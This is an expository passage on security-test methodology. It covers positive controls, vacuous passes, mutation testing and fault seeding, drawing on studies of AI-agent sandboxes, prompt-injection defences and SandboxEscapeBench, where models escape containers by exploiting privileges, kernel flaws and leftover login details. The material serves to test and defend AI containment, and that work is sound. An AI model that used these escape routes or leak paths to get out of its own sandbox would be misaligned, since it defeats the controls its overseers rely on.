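The fourth condition fails when the attack or check runs properly but nothing in the setup could produce the bad outcome. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) reports examples among rules about who may use which files and services. Three language models read plain-English descriptions of five public policies and wrote 113 rules for requests that a system should always refuse. The researchers then compared each rule with every possible request to find any that the rule would refuse but the policy allows.

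Twelve of the 113 rules passed because they applied to no request, and so could not refuse a legitimate one. For example, one sentence in a policy restricted what "Registered Private Receivers" could do, and all three models turned it into a rule, but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. An administrator who saw the pass might think that the rule was protecting something. The pass also doesn't show what will happen once a receiver registers and the rule starts to apply.

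The models had copied that sentence exactly. Wrong names can have the same effect. The researchers deliberately wrote six rules using the informal names in the descriptions, such as "stock refill notifications" for what the system calls a `stockRefillRequest`. None matched any request, and all six passed. They therefore also require each rule to apply to at least one request, which they can check in the same pass through the data.

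This problem has a long history in model checking, a technique in which a program checks whether a model of a system obeys a formal rule in every state it can reach. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the standard example, the rule that every request must be followed by an acknowledgment. A system that never produces a request obeys this rule, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is.

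Model checkers detect this problem in more or less the same way as swapping the acknowledgment for an explosion. The problem is now usually called vacuity, though Beatty and Bryant called it "antecedent failure" in 1994. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Kupferman and Vardi formally defined it in 2003 as a rule that holds even though some part of it makes no difference to the result. Beer and colleagues reported that in hardware verification at IBM, about 20% of formulas were typically trivially true during the first runs, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the assumed environment.

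Commercial model checkers now routinely check for vacuity, but *Bounded Loops* points out that no equivalent automatic check exists for the hand-written tests that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work. Such tests usually lack the formal rule whose parts a model checker can replace one by one.

### Missing evidence and lenient detectors

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, applies the idea to programs that check evidence. He defines a vacuous pass as an acceptance in which a required comparison or other check was absent, bypassed or never meaningfully carried out. More generally, a vacuous pass is one recorded without exercising or examining the thing to be tested. In Hill's cases, the program accepts something without making the comparison. He notes that this differs from vacuity in model checking, where the program does examine the rule,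 but the rule is trivially true.

Hill discovered the problem in his own software, which checks packages of test results. Each package contains headline numbers and the data behind them, so that anyone can recalculate them. An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, made a package with a headline count of 9,999 verdicts when the real data contained 3. He replaced the contents of the data file with the word "null" and correctly updated its checksum, the code that shows whether a file has changed. Hill's program confirmed the checksum, recalculated the results from a file with no results in it, found no mismatch and reported a pass. The checksum showed that the file was the one D'Erme had supplied, but not that it contained any evidence.

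Similar faults occur in widely used tools. Cosign checks signed statements about software, and a user can ask it for a particular type of statement. Hill cites a 2022 vulnerability in which Cosign could report success when no statement of that type was present, as long as some other statement had a valid signature. He also describes an experiment in which Ami and colleagues tested CryptoGuard, a program that looks for misused encryption in apps, on 2,515 Android apps with planted flaws. CryptoGuard could not handle apps with more than one code file of a certain kind, so it analysed only 871 of them until the researchers repaired it. The lack of warnings about the other 1,644 was not evidence that they were safe.

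A detector can also be wrong even when the evidence is complete. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, used DualGauge, a set of tests for programs written by AI. DualGauge runs each program, and a language model then judges the results. One test gives a program an enormous number to check that it has a limit that prevents an endless loop. The language model passed a program that had no such limit, even though it ran for 60 seconds until the test software shut it down.

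In two other tasks, the code did not run, and the judge passed every security test by reading it. Reading code can reveal flaws, but a pass based on reading is different evidence from a pass in a test that ran the code. In a much larger failure of this kind in the same study, the test software inserted a line where Python does not allow it, and 22 of 59 programs failed to start. Yet 44 of the 59 passed all their security tests. Only 15 did not, so at least 7 of the programs that never started must have passed. The total rose only to 46 after Farinha repaired the fault, so the security score alone would have given little reason to suspect that more than a third of the programs had not been running.

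His other set of tests, BaxBench, attacks complete web applications and records a separate result when it cannot finish an attack. One application refused any login request that contained an unexpected field. The test's login request contained one, so the application rejected it before one of the security tests could finish, and BaxBench listed the application as not assessed. In that experiment, BaxBench could not assess 5 of the 28 applications written without stricter security requirements and 10 of the 28 written with them, whose stricter checks had often blocked the test as well as any attacker.

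## Building the deliberately unsafe configuration

A tester can look for most of these faults at once by running the same attack in a setup where it ought to succeed. To build that setup, the tester should change only the safeguard whose effect they want to claim, and keep the attack, target, recording and detector the same.

An unsafe configuration can easily differ from the safe one in more ways than intended. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, compared a coding agent with and without a restrictive sandbox. Their sandbox configuration also added checks in the agent's own software, which could refuse a request before it reached the sandbox, so a refusal might have come from those checks alone. In another test, they had the agent try to write to a protected file under another name. The software checks examined only names and let the request through, but the sandbox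 refused it.

The attacker can also change between runs. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that moves suspected attackers from a website to an isolated copy of it. One of the attackers was ARTEX, a program that uses a language model to break into websites and keeps a memory of earlier work. In 22 of 176 recorded runs, its tools returned records of an earlier run against the same flaw. When the researchers left out the affected tasks, the defence still did better than having none. Using a fresh copy of ARTEX for each run would have avoided the problem.

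### Safeguards that overlap

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) ran 74 scripted attacks against a system that confines coding agents. All 74 succeeded in a run with no defences, which Commey calls a positive control. That run shows that each attack works, but not which defence stops it, so Commey also removed the defences one at a time. For example, 18 more attacks succeeded without the step that holds sensitive requests for human approval.

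Either of two other defences alone blocked a directory swap, in which a program replaces a folder with a link to somewhere else after the system has checked a file request but before it opens the file. One opens the path one folder at a time and refuses any link. The other stops the agent's programs from leaving a process in the background to make the swap. The attack succeeded in all ten trials with both defences removed, and in none of the ten with only one removed.

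A tester who removed only one of the two defences would see no escape and might conclude that the attack was broken. The trials with both removed show that the attack works, and the trials with one removed show that either defence alone is enough to stop it.

### Three ways to make a configuration unsafe

An escape appears in a report only if the attack arrives, the target works, the attacker acts, the effect is possible, something records the effect, and the detector scores it correctly. The usual ways of building a positive control each check different parts of this chain.

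| Method | Links it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the safeguard off | All six, on the attack's own route | The switch may do nothing, or may change something else as well |
| Use a route the safeguard doesn't cover | The detector, and any other links the two routes share | The attack's own route may not work even without the safeguard |
| Restore a version with a known flaw | All six, for that flaw | The old version may differ in other ways |

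Switching the safeguard off is usually the best choice, because the attack then takes the route that the safeguard is meant to close. The tester needs evidence that the safeguard was off, such as a list of the active firewall rules saved during each run. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for measuring sandboxes, requires a similar record that the relevant safeguard was active during execution before anyone claims containment.

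Some safeguards can't be turned off, for example because the vendor has built them into the product. The tester can then leave the safeguard on and reach the same target by a route it doesn't cover, but two routes that look alike may behave differently. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) had assumed that a sandbox that refused to write a file would also refuse to delete one. When tested, the real sandbox refused writes everywhere outside the agent's workspace, but it refused deletions only on the disk volume that held the workspace. One of the 66 attacks the paper could evaluate escaped this way.

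Restoring a version with a known flaw works well when the safeguard is a software patch. *NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for rebuilding vulnerable software in virtual machines. One example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. A client machine sends the server a message containing a planted secret number. An attacking machine then sends a malformed request, and the test checks whether the number appears in the data the server returns.

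The tester can restore either the vulnerable component alone or the whole system from the same period. Nguyen and colleagues used an old version of OpenSSL and kept everything else recent, which follows the one-change rule and avoids bringing back unrelated flaws. Restoring the whole system makes sense when the flaw depends on other parts of it, such as an old operating system kernel. For a fair comparison, the patched software then has to run on the same old system. Otherwise, a failed attack might be due to the newer kernel rather than the patch.

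Old software versions can be hard to find or get working. Roh and colleagues planned to use version 2.1.0 of the database CouchDB, but nobody had published a vulnerable image from the 2.x series, so they used 1.6.1. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of 368 memory flaws in which researchers reproduced only 54.9%, despite more than 3,600 hours of work.

### Testing a block on outbound connections

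Suppose the company now lets its document converter contact only a font server, and the firewall rule blocks every other connection. The tester sets up two listeners, which are programs that log incoming connections, on machines the tester owns. One has a forbidden address, and the other takes the font server's place at the permitted address. In each run, the script sends a new random code word to one listener, and the detector searches that listener's log for it.

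The tester makes 20 runs in each of three arms, or experimental conditions. The table shows two possible sets of results.

| Arm | Firewall rule | Destination | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on | On | Forbidden listener | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Block off | Off | Forbidden listener | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| Permitted | On | Permitted listener | 20/20 | 20/20 |

Result A is good evidence that the rule stops this script, since the block-off arm shows that the script and the listener both work. The permitted arm shows that the sandbox's network connection still works when the rule is on.

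The tester should mix the block-on and block-off runs in random order. If all the block-on runs came first, a listener that was down during them would produce the same results as a working block. If the order is random and the block has no effect, the chance that 20 connections in 40 runs would all fall in the 20 block-off runs is about 1 in 138 billion.

Result A doesn't rule out every fault. The tester may have switched the rule off by loading a different network profile, which also turned on name lookups. If the script contacts the forbidden listener by name, the connection may have failed in the block-on runs because the sandbox couldn't look up the name. A script that used the numerical address might then get out even with the block on. The permitted arm wouldn't reveal this if the sandbox had already stored the font server's address. A count of the packets the firewall dropped would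 help show whether the rule stopped the script.

Data could also leak through the permitted connection. Singh and Srinivasa gave their agent a legitimate reason to upload a status report. The sandbox had no network connection, so a program outside it sent approved requests for the agent, checking each request's destination but not its contents. In their first set of tests, this restored both legitimate uploads, but it also delivered secret data in both attack runs that used the approved destination. Similarly, a converter that can reach the font server may be able to send it confidential documents, and the block-on arm doesn't test for this.

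Result B provides no evidence about the rule. The permitted arm shows that the script can run and that the sandbox can send traffic, but several explanations remain for the empty log in the block-off arm:

- The forbidden listener is down, or the tester has its address wrong.
- The firewall never reloaded its settings, so the rule is still on.
- The office router blocks the connection too.
- A second safeguard in the sandbox blocks it.
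- The detector reads only the permitted listener's log.

The tester can try to connect to the forbidden listener from a machine outside the sandbox, save the active firewall rules during a run, and watch for packets leaving the sandbox. If packets leave and then disappear at the router, the company has some protection but can't attribute it to the firewall rule. The company may lose that protection if it moves the converter to a cloud server.

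Results A and B differ only in the block-off arm. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) includes two sandbox tests that match the other two arms. One passes if an AI agent can fetch a page from a website on the permitted list, and the other passes if the agent can't reach one that isn't. If the unlisted website were down, both tests would pass even with no block in place.

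The permitted arm matters too, because a result of 0/20 there and 20/20 in the block-off arm would mean the rule stops the attack by blocking everything. Singh and Srinivasa's restrictive sandbox had a similar problem in a larger set of tests. None of its 36 attack runs caused harm, but only 12 of its 24 harmless runs succeeded, and the 12 that needed the network all failed.

### Doc2Harness

*Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses controls on a larger scale. The researchers asked 19 AI models to each build three harnesses from a written specification. A harness is the software that connects a language model to files and tools. The researchers then ran 328 test cases on each harness, using a script in place of a real language model so that every harness received the same instructions.

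One requirement is that a harness's file tools must not read anything outside the workspace, the folder where the harness is supposed to work. The test puts a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, inside the workspace and points it at a file outside. The script then instructs the harness to open the link with its read tool. The test passes if the outside file's contents don't appear in the harness's requests to the model.

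A harness with a broken read tool would pass this test even with no protection against such links, because the outside file's contents can't appear if the tool can't read any file. Ge and colleagues call this a vacuous pass, and they use three kinds of control to detect it.

A channel control has the read tool open an ordinary file and checks that the file's contents appear in the requests to the model. If they don't, the harness isn't putting file contents where the test looks for them.

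A same-form control opens the same outside link through bash, a tool that runs system commands. The restriction covers only file tools, so bash should be able to read the outside file. If it can't, the link may be broken, and the harness may have had nothing to block.

A reverse control has the read tool open a link to a file inside the workspace. Such links are legitimate, so the file's contents should appear in the requests. If they don't, the harness may be refusing all links without checking where they lead. This control therefore serves as a benign-use check. If the contents do appear, the control also shows that file contents reach the requests, so the outside-link test doesn't need its own channel control.

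Together, these controls leave a small gap, because neither has the read tool follow a link out of the workspace while the restriction is off. If the outside link uses a full path and the inside link uses a relative one, a read tool that can't handle full paths would pass the test and both controls without checking whether a link leads outside. Turning the restriction off would reveal the problem, but each of the 57 harnesses has its own code, and there is no common switch for doing so.

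In 130 of the 328 cases, a pass counts only if the case's controls pass too. Of these, 114 have one control, 15 have two and one has three. Many of the other cases need a control less, because they look for something that should appear and would fail anyway if the tool were broken.

If a control fails, Ge and colleagues record a fail for every case that depends on it, even if the case itself passed. One control covers six cases, so a single fault can turn six passes into fails. This is reasonable for a benchmark that grades how well a model built the harness, because a broken read tool is a defect in the model's work. It would be wrong in the firewall example, where a dead listener leaves the runs inconclusive about whether the rule works. Even the best model in *Doc2Harness*, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 53% of the cases.

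### Checking a task before using it

Benchmark designers can run positive controls once, before admitting a task. Roh and colleagues built 20 websites with known flaws. They accepted a website only if the detector reported no break-in immediately after start-up and then reported one after a reference attack. The start-up check catches a detector that always reports a break-in. The reference attack shows that the flaw is present and that the detector can detect its exploitation.

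The researchers sent the reference attack through the same connection that the attacker under test would use, including its five-second limit on responses, because an attack that works when typed by hand might fail in the test. They also left out any flaw that required the website to connect back to the attacker, because their isolated network would have blocked the connection. All 20 websites passed this check.

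This procedure shows that a skilled attacker can break in, but not that the attacker under test can. Without any defence, ARTEX broke into 15 of these 20 websites and 20 of 40 in an older benchmark. With the simpler version of the defence, it broke into none of the real websites in 51 valid runs, so the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 7.0%. Counting only the 30 tasks where ARTEX had succeeded without the defence, the limit is 11.6%. The higher figure is a fairer measure of the defence, since ARTEX might have failed in the other 21 runs anyway.

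A detector that could never report a break-in on the real website would also have produced these zeros. Roh and colleagues therefore started new copies of 20 websites from the older benchmark and gave the detector each real website's secret, as a successful attacker would. The detector accepted all 20 secrets and rejected both an empty answer and the secret from the isolated copy. Because this check skips the attack, it supplements the reference attack but does not replace it.

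### Counting only attacks that work in the reference condition

In a paired design, the tester runs the same attacks with and without the safeguard and counts only those that succeed without it. In Singh and Srinivasa's first set of tests, none of the 14 attack runs with their sandbox caused harm, but 7 of the 14 runs without any defences also caused none. They point out that a harmless result doesn't show that the sandbox prevented anything if the attack fails even without defences.

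*The Agent in the Middle* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a paired design to study what happens when people use a website through an AI agent instead of its pages. The researchers started with 44 flaws and included each only after exploiting it through the ordinary website. They then tried the same attack through an interface built for agents, first with a script and then with an agent. All three conditions used the same vulnerable software and starting state.

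With the main interface, 40 of the 44 attacks worked for both the script and the agent. The other four failed for both because the interface didn't offer an operation or input they needed. A more restrictive interface, which accepted only plain-language queries, stopped 24 attacks when the script tried them, and the agent failed on another 3. Without the script, the researchers might have credited the agent with stopping all 27. This interface also supported only 23 of 50 ordinary tasks, so much of its apparent security came from its limited functionality.

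Choosing attacks because they succeeded once can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose each attack works half the time, and the tester keeps only those that worked in a single run without the safeguard. Even a useless safeguard will then seem to stop about half of them. The tester can avoid this by using one set of runs to choose the attacks and a separate set to measure how often they succeed without the safeguard.

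The results for ARTEX suggest that this concern is real. In the older benchmark, ARTEX broke into 15 undefended websites that also had a valid run with the simpler version of the defence. When the defence moved ARTEX to equally vulnerable copies of those websites, it broke into only 10 of the 15. But it also broke into copies of three websites that it had failed to break into without the defence. The copies contained decoys and responded slowly, so these were not exact repeats, but one run per condition is still weak evidence.

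### Running the unsafe arm without causing harm

An unsafe configuration lets an attack succeed, so the tester has to make sure it does no damage. The simplest precaution is to use dummy data. In Commey's tests, every value that an attacker might steal was a unique made-up string. No real password was at risk, and if a string appeared in a log, it showed exactly which data had leaked. The attacks that ran forbidden code only created a marker file outside the workspace.

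The targets should also belong to the testers. Yang and colleagues attacked only applications they had installed themselves, with invented accounts and data. Commey used local programs to stand in for outside servers and for a company's internal administration service. In the firewall example, connecting to someone else's server would send a stranger unwanted traffic, and the tester couldn't read its log.

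An outer layer of isolation limits the damage if the attack does more than expected. It should stay on in every arm, and the tester shouldn't count it as part of the safeguard. Roh and colleagues ran ARTEX on internal networks whose only route to the internet was a relay to its language model's provider. As controls on this outer layer, they confirmed before each arm that ARTEX could reach the model only through the relay, that it could reach its target but not outside machines, and that blocked attempts appeared in a log.

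The outer layer can spoil the positive control if it blocks the effect the test is meant to detect. In the firewall example, both listeners must be outside the sandbox but inside the outer layer. If the forbidden listener is on the public internet, the outer layer will block the connection, and the block-off arm will give 0/20 even if the script works.

Testers also need to clean up. Roh and colleagues accepted a website for their benchmark only if shutting it down left no container, network or stored data behind. They also decided not to publish their reference attacks, because these contain working exploits. For the firewall test, deleting the copy without the rule is safer than switching the rule back on, since someone might later deploy a half-restored copy.

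## Measuring how strong an attack and how small a fault the test can detect

If a script escapes from a sandbox with every safeguard off, the tester knows that the script runs and the detector works, but almost any attack would have succeeded there. The sandbox under test may have a much smaller weakness, such as one open port among thousands or a flaw that takes an expert two hours to exploit. A test that can detect only a total lack of safeguards will give a null result whether or not that weakness exists.

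A tester can find the limit of what a test detects by running positive controls that range from easy to hard. In the Dutch pharmacy's dye test, the limit was the narrowest tube that gave a visible blue. In a security test, a control can be hard because the attack relies on a weakness that is difficult to find or exploit, or because the fault is a change so small that few checks would notice it.

### A guaranteed weakness in an image classifier

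Weak attacks have been a problem for years in research on image classifiers, the programs that label pictures. An attacker can often make a classifier label a cat picture "dog" by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences, which they usually test by attacking them. If the attack finds no adversarial example within a set limit on the changes, there may be none, or the attack may be too weak to find one.

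Switching the defence off is a poor control here because an undefended classifier is easy to fool, and a defence can obstruct an attack's search without removing the weakness. Many attacks measure which small pixel changes push the classifier towards a wrong answer, make those changes and repeat. A defence that adds random noise can spoil these measurements while leaving many adversarial examples in place.

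Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a control that keeps such obstacles. Most of a classifier's layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into a label. The researchers keep the feature layers and replace only the last one. For each picture, they follow these steps:

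1. Make many copies with random changes well inside the limit.
2. Make one or more copies with random changes exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer to label the original and the first group "0" and the second group "1".
4. Check that the new layer labels all of them correctly, and skip the picture if it doesn't.
5. Run the original attack on the unaltered picture and record whether it finds a permitted change that produces a "1".

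Every copy from the second step contains a permitted change that turns a "0" into a "1", so the attack has at least one adversarial example to find. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the pictures.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this control to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For one of those two, the original attack succeeded on only 4% of the pictures in the control. The evaluation code had a bug that let parts of the network keep changing during the attack. After the researchers fixed the bug and let the attack take 75 steps instead of 20, it succeeded on every picture. The defended classifier's accuracy under attack fell from the 60% its developers had reported to 1% or less.

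All 13 evaluations had missed real weaknesses, and the control exposed 11 of these evaluations, a sensitivity of 85%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 98%. The count doesn't mean that 85% of published evaluations are weak, because 11 of the 13 defences were already known to be broken.

In one of the two misses, the attack worked, but the evaluation wrongly used it to steer the classifier away from the classifier's own answer instead of the correct one. When the classifier had mislabelled a picture, the attack could therefore correct the mistake. The altered classifier in the control always starts with the right answer, so the bug had no effect there. In the other miss, the control was too easy because random changes fooled the altered classifier more than 75% of the time.

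### Adjusting the difficulty

The random changes give a baseline. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend giving a random search about as many tries as the real attack. If the real attack does no better than the random search, it passed the test because the weakness was easy to find.

They can also make the control harder by training the last layer to label fewer of the permitted changes "1". They did this for one defence and compared three attacks. As the control got harder, two of the attacks succeeded less often, while the third kept succeeding on every picture. The same two attacks also made the real defence look better than it was, with apparent accuracies of 32% and 8%, compared with 0.7% under the third.

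A control can also be too hard, if the planted weakness is harder to find than the ones in the real defence. Four of the improved attacks failed the control even though they had broken the defences they targeted. A failed control is therefore a good reason to distrust a null result, but it doesn't invalidate an attack's successes.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting at the hardest setting and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with the random search. Readers learn more from the hardest setting the attack passed than from the word "passed", since almost any attack can pass if the tester makes the control easy enough.

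### Later work on weak attacks

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) applied the same control to a newer defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defence adds noise to copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. The attack from the original evaluation passed this control only 60% of the time. Stronger attacks then cut the defence's accuracy from 62% to 11% on one standard set of pictures and from 48% to 14% on another.

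In an earlier version of that report, a bug let the attack make changes ten times larger than the limit, so the defence looked even weaker than it was. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. A positive control wouldn't have revealed it, because an attack that breaks the rules finds planted weaknesses easily. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures with one program and checking them with another.

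Two implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts. A tester who has read that APGD is strong still needs to run a control with the copy they plan to use.

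Weak attacks have also made defences for language models look stronger than they were. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence and given more computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always make it stronger. In tests on Google's Gemini 2.0, attacks tuned on the undefended model sometimes worked better against the defended model than attacks tuned on the defended model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that the defence may have made successful attacks harder to find without removing the weakness. Testers should therefore also try attacks they developed on the unsafe configuration.

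Building the same guaranteed weakness into a language model would be hard, because the construction for image classifiers needs an exact limit on the permitted changes and a clear definition of a wrong answer. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, argues that problems in this field are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate.

Outsiders may also catch fewer mistakes. Independent researchers broke more than 50 published defences in earlier work, but *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that high computing costs will discourage them from doing the same for language models. Nasr and colleagues re-tested a dozen defences, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have more computing power than most. If few others can afford to re-test defences, the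 controls in the original evaluation matter more.

### SandboxEscapeBench

A tester can grade an attacker's ability to escape software containment by letting it try to break out of sandboxes with known weaknesses. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 such sandboxes for AI agents, which they describe in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026).

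Each sandbox is a container, which separates programs from the rest of a machine but shares its kernel, the core of the operating system. Some containers have careless settings, such as more privileges than they need. Others rely on a kernel, or on software that runs and manages containers, with known flaws. Each container runs inside a virtual machine that has no known weaknesses, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. The agent succeeds if it reads a secret text stored in the virtual machine but outside the container.

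A security expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, based mainly on how long a specialist would need to complete it. Each model had five attempts at each scenario. An attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The table shows results for two of the strongest models in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

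| Level | Estimated time for a specialist | Scenarios | Success of each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10 minutes | 3 | High |
| 2 | 10 to 30 minutes | 3 | High |
| 3 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 7 | 40% |
| 4 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 2 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 to 2 hours | 3 | 0% |

A single control at level 1 would have shown that both models can escape from a container, but not that they fail at levels 4 and 5.

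Marchand and colleagues also wrote a working solution for each scenario and had a model follow it, which confirmed that the scenario was solvable and that the scoring worked. In another set of runs, they told the model which weakness was present but not how to exploit it. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the harder scenarios, so finding the weakness had been a large part of the difficulty. The hint made little difference to GPT-5 when it had plenty of tokens.

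The ratings are only valid if the agent uses the intended weakness. During development, models found four unintended ways out. Two relied on default login details that the researchers had left in the virtual machine. The other two used different flaws in old kernels that the researchers had installed to include one particular flaw. If the researchers hadn't checked how the agents escaped, an easy way out could have counted as a success at level 5. They closed these routes and now read the transcripts of successful runs.

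### What a failed escape elsewhere would mean

Suppose a company puts Opus 4.5 in one of the company's containers, tells it to escape and gives it 2.5 million tokens, and it fails. If the container had a weakness like those at levels 1 and 2, the model would probably have escaped, so the failure is fairly good evidence against such weaknesses. It is almost no evidence against weaknesses like those at levels 4 and 5, because the model didn't exploit any of those even when they were known to be there.

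At level 3, the model's sensitivity is about 0.4, so by the odds formula one failure multiplies the odds that the container has no such weakness by 1.7. If the model has a 40% chance of exploiting each level 3 weakness on every attempt, five failures multiply the odds by about 13. But if it always exploits 40% of these weaknesses and never exploits the rest, five failures still multiply them by only 1.7. The average for the level is the same in both cases, so the company would need the results for each scenario to tell which case applies.

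Even a score of zero is uncertain, because five failures at one scenario are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Success also rose with the number of tokens across the whole benchmark, and Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of success at one budget doesn't rule out a weakness. The company's result therefore applies only to the model, budget and tools it used, and a real attacker may have a larger budget.

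An agent can also fail because it stops trying. GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before its tokens ran out in 92% of its failed attempts, whereas Opus 4.5 always continued until they ran out. A failure by GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence that the container is secure, because another model, or the same model with a different prompt, might have persisted.

Within two months, the researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario and in 76 of its 90 attempts. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in about half of its attempts, although with a fortieth of the tokens. Since Mythos Preview can pass every level, its failure to escape from another container would be good evidence that the container has no weaknesses like these 18, but the benchmark can't show how it would do against harder ones.

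In all 14 of its failed attempts, Mythos Preview crashed the sandbox and could no longer act. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash in a real system would attract attention and stop the agent. That makes sense for estimating how often an agent would escape unnoticed, but "inconclusive" is a better label for these runs when testing whether the model can exploit the weakness.

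### Mutation testing

A fault can be difficult to detect even without a skilled attacker, simply because it makes so little difference. Programmers have a method for measuring how well their tests detect small faults, called mutation testing. It works like this:

1. Run the tests on the unaltered program and confirm that they all pass.
2. Make one small break in a copy of the program, such as deleting a line or changing a number. The broken copy is called a mutant.
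3. Run the tests again. If any test fails, the tests have caught the mutant.
4. Discard the copy and repeat the process with a different break.
5. Divide the number of mutants caught by the total number.

Each mutant is a small positive control for the tests. Suppose the document converter refuses files larger than 10 megabytes. A mutant that removes this limit has a large fault, which a test with a 50-megabyte file would catch. If another mutant refuses files of 10 megabytes or more, only a file of exactly 10 megabytes would reveal the change. Tests that catch the first mutant but miss the second can detect a missing limit but not a slightly wrong one.

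### Removing a verifier's refusals one by one

Hill used this method on his program for checking packages of test results, after repairing the flaw that let it accept a package with an empty data file. The repaired program had 112 lines that each recorded a reason to refuse a package, and he deleted them one at a time. A deletion counted as caught if one of the program's tests failed, if the program stopped accepting a valid package, or if it stopped refusing any of 16 falsified packages.

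Only 37 of the 112 deletions were caught.

Hill had made the 16 falsified packages to prove that his program could refuse bad evidence. On their own, they caught 10 deletions, and they could not have caught more than 16. If the program refuses a package for a single reason, only one deletion can make it accept that package. If it refuses for two independent reasons, no single deletion is enough, just as removing only one of two overlapping defences didn't let Commey's directory swap through. A few forgeries can therefore show that a program can refuse something while leaving most of its refusals untested.

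Fixing known flaws didn't help much either. Hill found four more ways to forge a package, fixed them and added a falsified package for each. The fixes added seven refusals, and the score went from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. He then wrote tests for the refusals that his first run had shown were untested, which raised the score to 112 of 119. In a later version of the program, the tests caught all 143 deletions that he counted.

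Hill wrote the new tests to catch the deletions that had been missed, so the perfect score mainly confirms that they catch those deletions. To estimate how many other faults the tests would catch, he would need faults that he hadn't used to write them. He also measured only his own software, and other programs may have very different scores.

After fixing the four flaws, Hill initially got a score of 119 out of 119, but the true score was 39. Two tests were already failing before he deleted anything, and his software treated any failure as a catch, so it counted every deletion as caught. He now requires all the tests to pass on the unaltered program first, which serves as a negative control.

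Deleting refusals also can't reveal that a needed refusal was never written. Hill's list of missed deletions identified the weaknesses behind three of the four forgeries, which avoided refusals his tests had failed to protect. The fourth worked because the program had no rule requiring every evidence file to be covered by some check. Since there was no such rule to delete, Hill's tests could have caught every deletion and still missed that gap.

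### Estimating sensitivity from planted faults

In fault seeding, a related method, someone plants a known number of faults in a system, and a tester who doesn't know where they are looks for faults of any kind. The share of planted faults the tester finds is an estimate of the share of real faults the tester would find.

Suppose the company's firewall has grown to several hundred rules. A colleague plants 20 faults in a copy of the settings, and the tester finds 18 of them and no others. The estimated sensitivity is 18/20, or 90%, but with only 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.

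If the true sensitivity is 90%, finding no real faults multiplies the odds that the firewall has no faults, rather than exactly one, by 10. At the lower end of the interval, it multiplies them by only about 3. If the tester had instead found nine real faults, the estimate at 90% sensitivity would be ten in total, with one still to find.

The average can also hide where detection stops. The 20 faults might have consisted of these three types.

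| Planted fault | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| A whole rule is missing | 8 | 8 |
| One port is open | 6 | 6 |
| One port is open only while the firewall restarts | 6 | 4 |

The tester found every fault of the first two types but only four of the six brief openings. If the company is worried about brief openings, 67% is a better estimate than 90%, although it is based on only those six faults. The colleague should plant more faults near the point where the tester starts to miss them.

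Planted faults can interfere with one another. If one opens every port, the tester can't detect that another opens a single port. Mutation testing avoids this by planting one fault at a time, but it needs a new run for each fault.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The 90% figure applies only to real faults that are about as easy to find as the planted ones. Suppose half of the firewall's real faults are like the planted ones and half come from an unusual interaction between two rules, which the tester notices only 20% of the time. The overall sensitivity is then 55%, and finding no real faults multiplies the odds by about 2 instead of 10. The tester can't detect this lower sensitivity from the planted faults, because none of them involves such an interaction.

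The most direct evidence Hill cites on this question is a study by René Just and colleagues of 357 real faults in five programs. They found that test suites that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the program the tests run. For 73% of the real faults, tests able to reveal the fault also tended to catch common kinds of mutants. Mutation scores are therefore useful for ordinary software, but they don't account for the 17% of real faults that had no such link to any mutant.

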